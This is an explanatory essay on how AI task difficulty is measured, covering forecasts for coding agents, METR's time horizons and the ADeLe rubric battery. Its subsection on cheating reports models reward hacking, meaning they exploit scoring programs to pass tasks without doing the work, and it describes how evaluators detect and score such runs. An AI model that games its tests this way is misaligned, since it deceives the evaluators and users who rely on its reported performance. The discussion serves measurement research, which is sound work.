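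Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extended this to coding agents, which are language models that work on software through a *scaffold* of tools and instructions. Testing one agent on SWE-bench Verified costs 350 to 500 dollars on average, so a forecast is worth having. They used four benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems reported in Python projects.
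- SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks of the same kind from a wider range of projects.
- GSO asks agents to make programs run faster.
- Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets tasks in a computer's command line.

Ge and colleagues first fitted a Rasch model to the agents' results to estimate each task's difficulty. They then trained a regression to predict that difficulty from an embedding of the task (a long list of numbers that a language model produces from a text) and 15 ratings by a language model, for example of how much specialist knowledge the task requires. The language model based its ratings on the problem statement, the surrounding code, the tests that check the answer, and the correct solution.

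The forecasts were judged by AUC. Across pairs of one success and one failure, AUC is the fraction in which the success had received the higher predicted probability, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. For every task, the baseline predicts the agent's average success rate on the training tasks. The upper bound comes from a Rasch model already fitted to the results being predicted.

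| AUC on new tasks | Baseline | Predicted difficulty | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The features close about 54% of the gap between baseline and upper bound on SWE-bench Verified, and about 30% on Terminal-Bench. A task's description can therefore be used to predict a good part of its difficulty, but far from all of it.

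Much of the useful information lay outside the problem statement. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.786 with ratings based on the statement alone and 0.845 with ratings based on all the material. On GSO, leaving out the solution lowered the AUC from 0.774 to 0.728. This makes sense because a GSO agent has to reach 95% of the speed of an expert's solution, and the statement doesn't show how fast that solution is. On Terminal-Bench, the extra material added only 0.010, hardly more than the variation between runs.

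Ge and colleagues also tried a harder test, predicting results on an entire benchmark from the other three. Few complete agents appear on more than one benchmark, so they treated each agent's ability as the sum of its language model's ability and its scaffold's. The best version, which used only the ratings, reached 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro (baseline 0.571) and 0.743 on GSO (baseline 0.637), with upper bounds of about 0.91. They describe such forecasts as a coarse first estimate.

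On SWE-bench Verified, the split into model and scaffold predicted the results of new combinations of models and scaffolds already in the data with an AUC of 0.930, close to the upper bound of 0.949. It can't make predictions for a model or scaffold that is missing from the data. Ge and colleagues also expect that simply adding the contributions of model and scaffold may stop working as companies train models together with their own scaffolds.

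Predicting difficulty from a question's features addresses the objection about filtered questions better than the one about rivals. If a question's features are ordinary, its predicted difficulty doesn't rise because M happens to fail it. But the regression is fitted to difficulties that came from a particular set of agents, and if those agents share a weakness, the predictions will include it as if it were a property of the tasks. Lalor and colleagues therefore still class such models as population-based. Rubric scales instead use the rated demand itself as the difficulty, without fitting it to anyone's results.

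## Difficulty measured in human working time: METR's time horizons

An evaluator can also measure a task's difficulty by timing people at it, before any AI system has tried it. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, does this mainly for tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the *time horizon*. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time skilled people take to do the task.

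A 50% horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It doesn't mean that the system works for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Timing the people

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97, from HCAST, range from one minute to 30 hours. One of them, rated at nine minutes, is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The other seven, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems, all rated at eight hours.

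Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The people had about five years of relevant experience on average, and on the HCAST tasks METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

A task's rating is normally the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted AI performance better than the ordinary average did. For 21 tasks, they relied on researchers' estimates. On the RE-Bench tasks, people instead had eight hours to get the best score they could, and an AI system passes if it matches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours.

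The ratings leave out failed attempts, so a task that nine in ten people finish in two hours gets the same rating as one that only two in ten finish in that time. Thurstone kept difficulty and time on separate axes, so he could have told these tasks apart.

Kwa and colleagues left the failures out because many of them gave little information about the task. Some people lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme encouraged others to give up early and move on to work where they expected to earn more. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people, the human 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low. Thurstone's definition also has this problem of giving up, but here it affects the people used to set the scale.

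### The fitted curve

An AI system attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits this curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln H − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, H is the system's 50% horizon, and β is the system's slope. The formula is the logistic one from the first section, with ln H as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. Because of the logarithm, difficulty rises as much from one minute to two as from eight hours to sixteen. METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so a family of four counts twice as much as a single task instead of four times as much.

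The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

p-horizon = H × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is H × (1/4)^(1/β), where H is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, so the 80% horizon is far shorter than the 50% horizon when the curve is flat. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, it was four to six times shorter.

Kwa and colleagues credit item response theory for the method and don't cite Thurstone, but their 50% horizon has the same form as his definition. They depart from ordinary item response theory by using human times to set the difficulties and by giving a slope to each system instead of each item. They can therefore fit each system separately, so adding a new system can't change an older one's horizon, whereas it can when difficulties are estimated from other systems' results. Timing a different group of people would change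 the horizon, though.

Because the curve is fitted with only two numbers, a system's 80% horizon can fall even if the system hasn't become worse at any task. METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limits that this can happen when the system gets better at tasks where it used to succeed 20% of the time, because the improvement can make the fitted curve flatter.

### Claude Opus 4.5 as a worked example

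AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. Its 50% horizon on the original suite was 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The calculations that follow use the 289- and 27-minute figures and aren't METR's.

The increase from 27 to 289 minutes is a factor of 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. Over that range, the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), falls from ln 4 = 1.39 to 0. It therefore falls by 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41, per doubling, which corresponds to β = 0.58. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings below the 50% point, so its predicted success rate is 1/(1 + e^(−0.41 × 2.27)), or about 71%.

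The curve is so flat that the area under it, measured over minutes, is infinite. Far beyond the 50% point, each tenfold increase in task length multiplies the success rate by about 0.26 and the width of the strip under the curve by 10. Each strip therefore has about 2.6 times the area of the one before, and the total grows without limit. In terms of the earlier ladders of problems, the median difficulty at which the model starts to fail is 289 minutes, and the mean is infinite.

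The area over minutes is finite only when β is greater than 1, that is, when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. For the earlier models, the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon, so their area is infinite as well.

The area does exist if difficulty is counted in doublings from one minute. The 50% point is then log₂ 289 = 8.17, and the exact formula for a logistic curve gives an area of 8.26, equivalent to 307 minutes. But the starting point is arbitrary, and changing it changes the area. Starting from one second gives the equivalent of 291 minutes, and starting from one hour gives 513, while the 50% point stays at 289 minutes. Hernández-Orallo wanted a scale of difficulty with a real zero and units that can be added together. Minutes meet both requirements, but the area doesn't exist when difficulty is measured in minutes.

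### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for METR's results. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines exponentially, as with radioactive decay, and each agent has a half-life equal to its 50% horizon:

P = 2^(−t/H)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing a 289-minute task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long, because it has to get through two such stretches. From the same 50% point, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 289 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 93 minutes. The area under the curve of success probability against task length is finite, at 289/ln 2 = 417 minutes.

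METR's figure of 27 minutes can't by itself refute the prediction of 93, since it also comes from a fitted formula. Better evidence came from Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has one more number than Ord's, κ (kappa):

P = 2^(−(t/H)^κ)

A κ of 1 gives Ord's model, and a κ below 1 means that the chance of failing per minute declines as the task goes on. According to mstak999's *The Half-Life Tax*, Hamilton's values of κ were about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He now thinks that agents do better than his first model predicted on tasks beyond the 50% point, and worse on shorter ones.

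The next table compares the three curves when all of them pass through one half at 289 minutes.

| | METR's logistic | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 1 minute | 96% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Success at 1 hour | 71% | 76% | 87% |
| Success at 20 hours | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Success at 100 hours | 15% | 1.4% | almost 0 |
| 80% horizon | 27 minutes | 44 minutes | 93 minutes |
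| Area | infinite | 801 minutes | 417 minutes |

In March 2026, METR (2026) tested several curves by removing one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the family left out. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. The ordinary logistic and the Weibull did about equally well. The results are therefore evidence against a constant failure rate, but they don't show which of the other two curves is better. That choice matters because the area is finite for one and not for the other. The suite contained no tasks over 30 hours, where those two curves differ most.

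The failure rate can decline over the course of a task even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the others. It fails 28% of all the tasks in the first hour but only 22% of the remaining ones in the second, because most of those are the easier tasks.

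METR's results fit this explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, it would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64. The time a task takes humans therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for GPT-5.

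### The longest horizons

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. The table gives a few of METR's values, with 95% intervals for the two most uncertain.

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | |
| o1 | 39 minutes | |
| o3 | 110 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
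| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four values come from the original suite. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the new version as nearly saturated.

To find a 50% point, an evaluator needs tasks that the model mostly fails as well as tasks that it mostly solves. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few tasks that could set an upper bound on its ability. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. The shortage of long tasks was acute for Mythos Preview, as only 5 of the 228 tasks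 were 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

METR's March analysis shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's time horizon. Without the tasks that METR has made public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench problems. One possible explanation is that the model had seen these problems in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR notes that the model is generally strong at optimisation problems like these.

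Failures on very easy tasks also affect the estimated horizons. METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. The occasional failures on short tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which pushed the 50% horizon out to longer tasks. After the change, the two horizons differ by a factor of about 4.5 at most, close to the factor of four below which the area over minutes is finite. That area therefore depends heavily on a few failures on trivial tasks.

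The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest ratings are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. This noise also flattens the curve of success against task length, so a low 80% horizon may partly reflect errors in the ratings rather than uneven performance by the model.

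METR published its next update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand and come without an interval. Intervals on the older suite were wide, so the figures are better evidence that horizons are growing than of their exact length.

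### Whether human time measures difficulty

The time a task takes humans predicts how often AI models succeed at it. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate across the original suite. That is impressive for a measure that anyone can understand and that doesn't depend on the models' own results. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes METR's hope for an "omnibenchmark", a common unit for almost any model on almost any task.

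Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects the premise that human time can measure difficulty. He mentions counting the letter r in "strawberry", which takes a person seconds and which language models notoriously got wrong. One counterexample doesn't undo a strong correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that a horizon measured on one kind of work applies to others. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

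A task can also take people a long time for reasons other than difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of a 5-to-15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's definition excludes the most obvious case, in which a long task is just many short ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

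A more serious problem is that a task's difficulty rating depends on whose time is used. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's own software projects and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same problems. One job, writing simple comments across ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 would predict a 91% success rate on that job if it were rated at 5 minutes, and 66% if it were rated at 93.

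Kwa and colleagues tried three models on a handful of these problems. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. The test was small, but it supports METR's advice to read a horizon as the time a new hire or a freelancer would need. Someone who already knows the project would need much less.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers, and that the tasks are unrealistic. If the sample made all the times three times too long, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the order of the models and the rate of doubling would not change. An error in the times for only the long tasks would distort the trend as well as the horizons.

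Kwa and colleagues have evidence on the second complaint. They scored tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", with points for features such as a changing environment or a resource that the agent can use only once. Among tasks that take humans the same time, each extra point lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points. None of their tasks scored above 8, but they thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Human time alone would therefore overstate how well a model does at messy work. However, success rates improved as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, so the objection affects how long the horizons are more than how fast they grow, at least for the models they tested up to 2025.

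Newer figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents completed research tasks inside the company without help:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the two groups in the October figures are placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through them reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours and has a slope of 0.46 per doubling. This is a rough calculation from two points, but the slope is close to that of Claude Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon is about one-eighteenth of a 40-hour working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses this kind of data to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He attributes the overestimate to benchmarks favouring tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong.

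He has a good case about the level, but the gap may be due as much to the people as to the tasks. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know the work, the difference between contractors and maintainers could explain much of the factor of 18. The kind of work also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and at 25% of those that involved writing code for running its models, so no single time horizon describes both.

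### Successes obtained by cheating

A model can pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to look for suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

The decision can have a large effect because the curves are so flat. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 runs on 16-hour tasks, 10 of those passes were cheats, and its slope is 0.41 per doubling, as for Claude Opus 4.5.

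| Treatment of the 10 runs | Success at 16 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 50% | 16 hours |
| Leave them out | 44% | 10.9 hours |
| Count them as failures | 40% | 8 hours |

With a slope of 2 per doubling, counting the cheats as failures would lower the horizon only to 13.9 hours.

Counting cheating runs as failures measures what the model did when given the task. Excluding them comes closer to measuring what it could do, but assumes that without cheating it would have succeeded as often on those runs as on the others. That is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. Counting them as successes would measure skill at passing tests, but hardly anyone uses "the difficulty of a software task" to mean the difficulty of passing its tests.

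Metavert describes agents that lost marks for aiming at the score threshold stated in their instructions, although they had done what the instructions asked. In such cases the task is at fault. METR changed or removed some tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 because they had confusing descriptions or were easy to cheat on.

### Computing budget as the time allowed

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent of Thurstone's unlimited time is an unlimited computing budget, which evaluators usually count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the agent's success rate keeps rising with the budget, its time horizon measures only its ability at the budget tested, like a score on a timed test. If the success rate levels off, the horizon is closer to ability as Thurstone defined it.

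Kwa and colleagues plotted models' success rates against token cost. Every model did better with a larger budget, but most levelled off at a budget well below METR's limit. This suggests that METR's original horizons are close to the plateau. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones that can work usefully for longer may level off at a higher budget, or not at any affordable one.

A plateau may also reflect how an agent uses its budget more than what the model can do. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that in half of them the agent had abandoned the task too early, a failure that a larger token budget can't fix. A time horizon that includes such failures understates ability as Thurstone defined it, at least if his definition is read strictly as allowing unlimited time.

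More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert's time would have cost, so one could spend more on the agents, for example by running several attempts and keeping the best, and still pay less than for the expert.

How much this would help depends on why the agent fails. If it has an independent even chance on every attempt at every task, and someone can recognise a correct answer, four attempts raise its success rate from 50% to 94%. But on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 had mixed results on only a third of the tasks. Suppose that it has an even chance on each attempt at those, always solves half of the others and always fails the rest. Its success rate is then 50% with one attempt and 65% with four, and more attempts can't raise it above 67%.

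## Difficulty rated by rubrics: the ADeLe battery

The time a person needs for a task puts every kind of difficulty on one scale, so we can't tell from the time alone whether a two-hour task needs specialist knowledge, a long chain of reasoning or just patience. The ADeLe battery (short for "annotated demand levels") rates these demands separately. Zhou and colleagues took 16,108 items from existing benchmarks and had a language model rate how much each item requires of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. They call each rating a *demand level*, and they used the ratings to measure 15 language models, including the rater itself.

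### Eighteen rubrics

Each rubric is a written guide to one dimension. It defines the dimension, describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (5 or above), and gives three sample items for each level. The 18 dimensions fall into three groups:

- Eleven are general abilities: attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, monitoring one's own thinking, knowing what one doesn't know, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and spatial reasoning.
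- Five are kinds of knowledge: natural, social, applied and formal sciences, and everyday knowledge.
- Two make an item harder in other ways. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, and *volume* reflects how long it takes to read and complete.

A nineteenth rating, *unguessability*, is the percentage chance that a guess is wrong, so a question with four options gets 75.

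In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver has to predict where Sally will look. The test might get 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As must be Bs might get 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds.

Zhou and colleagues tied the levels to how rare a correct answer would be among people, so that a level would mean much the same in every dimension. An item's level is the smallest number l for which a random sample of 10^l people would have at least a 95% chance of including someone who solves it. (The paper has "highest" instead of "smallest", but a larger sample is always more likely to include a solver, so there is no highest such number.) A sample of 1,000 people reaches 95% if about 0.3% of people can solve the item, because the chance that nobody in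 the sample solves it is 0.997^1000, or about 0.05. The last column of this table is calculated the same way.

| Level | Schooling, for knowledge | Sample size | People who could solve the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary school | 10 | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | Middle school | 100 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | High school | 1,000 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | Undergraduate | 10,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5+ | Graduate | 100,000 or more | under 0.03% |

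Far more than 3% of people finish high school, but questions are more specialised at higher levels, so few high-school graduates could answer any particular one. Zhou and colleagues call the link between a question's level and the share of people who could answer it a rule of thumb, and leave a proper calibration to future work. The levels therefore depend loosely on what people know, and not on which AI systems exist.

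The team chose the dimensions before looking at results. The *ADELE technical blog* presents this as an alternative to discovering capabilities afterwards by statistical analysis. The usual method, factor analysis, looks for a few hidden abilities that would explain why some systems do well on the same tests. Zhou and colleagues point out that two such analyses of language models, only months apart, found three hidden abilities and one respectively, probably because they used different samples of models.

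### A language model as rater

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the battery's 16,108 items on 18 rubrics each, which made 289,944 ratings in all. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one rubric, so one person would have needed between 2,900 and 5,800 hours to do the same work.

To check it, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 items, 50 for each rubric, with three people on every item. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise the majority decided. Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's ratings with these using an index called r_WG:

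r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance expected from random ratings)

The index is 1 for perfect agreement, and researchers usually take 0.7 as good. It averaged 0.83 among the people before their discussions and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the people's final ratings, with a range of 0.75 to 0.94 across the rubrics. (The 2025 preprint calls the second set of figures Spearman correlations in one place, which would mean something different.)

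An index of 0.86 still allows a lot of error. Random ratings on six levels have a variance of 35/12, or about 2.9. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, which gives an index of 0.83. If we average the index over items, GPT-4o could reach 0.86 by matching the people on a fifth of the items and being one level off on the rest, or by matching them on four-fifths and being two levels off on the rest. Random errors of this size largely cancel out over hundreds of items, but a steady bias wouldn't, and even random errors matter when predicting the result on a single item.

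Other models gave similar ratings. DeepSeek-V3 reached an average index of 0.83, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.74. The ratings therefore don't depend on peculiarities of GPT-4o alone, though all three raters are language models and may misjudge the same items.

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to filter the items. They started with 21,996 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o checked these for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, and they removed the items it rated worst. Then GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both graded GPT-4o's answers, and about 12% of the remaining items were dropped because the two graders didn't confidently agree. A manual check of 100 grades from the final battery found 98 correct. Still, the agreement filter kept the items on which GPT-4o's successes and failures were clearest, which may be one reason GPT-4o was the most predictable of the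 15 models.

### From ratings to an ability

Ideally, an evaluator would measure an ability with pure items, which demand that ability and nothing else, but hardly any exist. Covering every combination of 6 levels on 19 dimensions is also impossible, because it would take 6^19 items, or about 600 trillion.

Zhou and colleagues use a compromise that they call a dominant slice. For level l of one dimension, they keep the items rated l on that dimension and no higher than l on any other. Suppose three items have these ratings, with every other rating at 1 or below:

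| Item | Natural science | Logic | Volume | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 2 | Natural science, level 3 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 2 | Natural science and logic, level 3 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 1 | Logic, level 4 |

Item R requires as much knowledge of natural science as item P, but a model may fail R because of the logic, so failing R is weak evidence that the model lacks that knowledge.

This selection gives a success rate for each level from 1 to 5. Level 0 has no items, because every item demands something. Zhou and colleagues then fit a logistic curve to the success rates, giving equal weight to each level with at least 100 items and less weight to levels with fewer. They also add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it as much weight as all the real points together. The ability is the area under the fitted curve from 0 upwards, which for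 most curves is close to the level at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

The ADeLe paper describes an ability as the level at which a model has an even chance of success, provided that no other demand is higher. It cites p. 249, the first page of Thurstone's 1937 article, for this meaning. However, it doesn't adopt his condition of unlimited time. The models had token limits, which are the machine equivalent of time limits. Most could write up to 2,000 tokens per answer, while the reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, could write up to 16,384.

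The curve also has no floor for guessing. The unguessability rating helps predict results on individual items, but the selection doesn't use it, so lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions raise the measured abilities slightly.

### One ability at 62% and below 40%

The paper's main example is Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest model in the study, on knowledge of natural science. The selection leaves about 3,786 items. The model solves 62% of them, and its ability is 4.3.

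Now suppose someone adds 500 copies of each of the 699 level-5 items to the test. These copies make up 99% of the new test, so the model's accuracy drops almost to its success rate at level 5, which is below 40%. Its ability stays at 4.3 because its success rate at each level hasn't changed.

This result depends on weighting the levels equally. If every item had the same weight in the fit, the copies would together far outweigh the other items, and the curve would shift towards the level-5 success rate unless it already passed through that rate.

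Zhou and colleagues compare the copying to adversarial testing, but adversarial testers add new questions that models fail. Suppose the model solves 38% of the 699 original level-5 items, and someone adds 699 more that it fails. Its success rate at level 5 falls to 19%, and its ability falls too. Ability depends on which items represent each level, not on how many there are.

It also depends on what else those items demand. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of meeting each level-4 demand, independently of the others. It solves 80% of items with one level-4 demand, but only 0.8^4, or 41%, of items with four. The selection treats both kinds as level-4 items. A battery whose difficult science questions also require difficult reasoning would therefore give the model a lower ability in science than one whose science questions require easier reasoning. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement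 that the selection makes the results depend on how the demands correlate in the battery.

The opposite mistake can happen with a model that is very good at logic and very poor at spatial reasoning. If it fails an item rated 3 for logic and 2 for spatial reasoning, the failure counts against its logic. The item isn't used to measure its spatial ability, because the logic rating is higher.

To test the stability of the models' profiles, Zhou and colleagues thinned out items whose ratings closely resembled those of their neighbours. The profiles hardly changed with the remaining 6,179 items, which suggests that redundant items weren't distorting the abilities. Since the smaller set comes from the same benchmarks, we can't tell from this test how much the abilities would change with different benchmarks.

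### Explaining the percentages

The abilities help explain the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B from the first section, which ranged from 90.50% on GSM8K to 13.30% on OlymMATH Hard. The model's abilities are 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in learning and abstraction. A typical GSM8K item demands only 2, 1 and 0 on these dimensions, far below the model's abilities. A typical OlymMATH Hard item demands around 4, and 5 on some dimensions. Zhou and colleagues reason that the model's GSM8K score would hardly change if its quantitative ability dropped to 3, but would change greatly if that ability dropped to 1.

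Researchers can also use the ratings to check whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions. On the abilities the benchmark is meant to test, the average demand should be at least 2 and the standard deviation at least 1, so that the items cover a range of levels. On all other dimensions, the average should be below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. One made from civil service examinations, meant to test logical reasoning, had a wide range of demands on knowledge of applied and social sciences but not on logic. The items in MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, varied mostly in how much text the model had to search.

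The cut-offs of 1 and 2 are arbitrary, and some overlap is unavoidable (an Olympiad-level mathematics problem always requires some abstraction). But the result explains why two benchmarks presented as tests of reasoning can give such different scores.

### Model size and reasoning

Six of the 15 models came from OpenAI, five were Llama models from Meta, and four were small models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1, meaning it trained them on R1's output. Accuracy on the whole battery ranged from 10% for OpenAI's Babbage-002 to 84% for its o1. All 15 models are old by 2026 standards, so the pattern of results now matters more than the values.

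Ability in all five kinds of knowledge mostly rose with model size, and small distilled models had lower abilities. Reasoning models did better in logical and quantitative reasoning, as one would expect, but also in identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. These gains appeared even in a distilled model with 7 billion parameters.

The gain in modelling other minds is the most surprising of these results. It is also the least certain, because only about 300 items test it, as Zhou and colleagues note in the preprint. The reasoning models' larger token limit complicates all the comparisons. Thurstone would have wanted to know whether the other models had already reached their plateau at 2,000 tokens.

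Within the Llama and DeepSeek families, abilities rose with size, but the step from the second-largest model to the largest added little on nearly every dimension. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence of diminishing returns. They argue that ordinary accuracy can't show this clearly, because it levels off near 100% whether or not the models are still improving. An open-ended scale avoids that ceiling, but the small gain at the largest size could still come partly from the fit, because the artificial point at level 20 lowers some high abilities.

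### Predicting success on single items

To find out whether the demand ratings can predict a model's result on one particular problem, as an average score can't, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. It was a random forest of decision trees. Its input was an item's 19 ratings, and its output was the probability that the model would solve the item. They compared it with two predictors that use the text of the question instead:

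- One was another random forest, which used the average of the word vectors in the question. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning.
- The other was a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict success from the full text.

The ADeLe study measured discrimination by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for coding agents. If a predictor assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two successes and 0.7 and 0.2 to two failures, the success has the higher probability in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Predicting the model's average accuracy for every item gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

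These are the averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| AUROC | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model at telling successes from failures, but they did better on tasks that the predictors hadn't seen in training. When Zhou and colleagues held back whole benchmarks, the ratings still reached 0.75, while the two other predictors lost much more. A fine-tuned model can learn that questions with a certain wording tend to be hard, which stops being useful when the wording changes. The ratings describe what a question demands, such as how much logic it needs, and this information remains useful on new tasks.

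The ratings also gave better-calibrated probabilities. Zhou and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bands and compared the average prediction in each with the actual success rate. For predictions based on the ratings, the average gap was about 0.01 on familiar tasks, 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. The fine-tuned model's gap on familiar tasks was 0.04.

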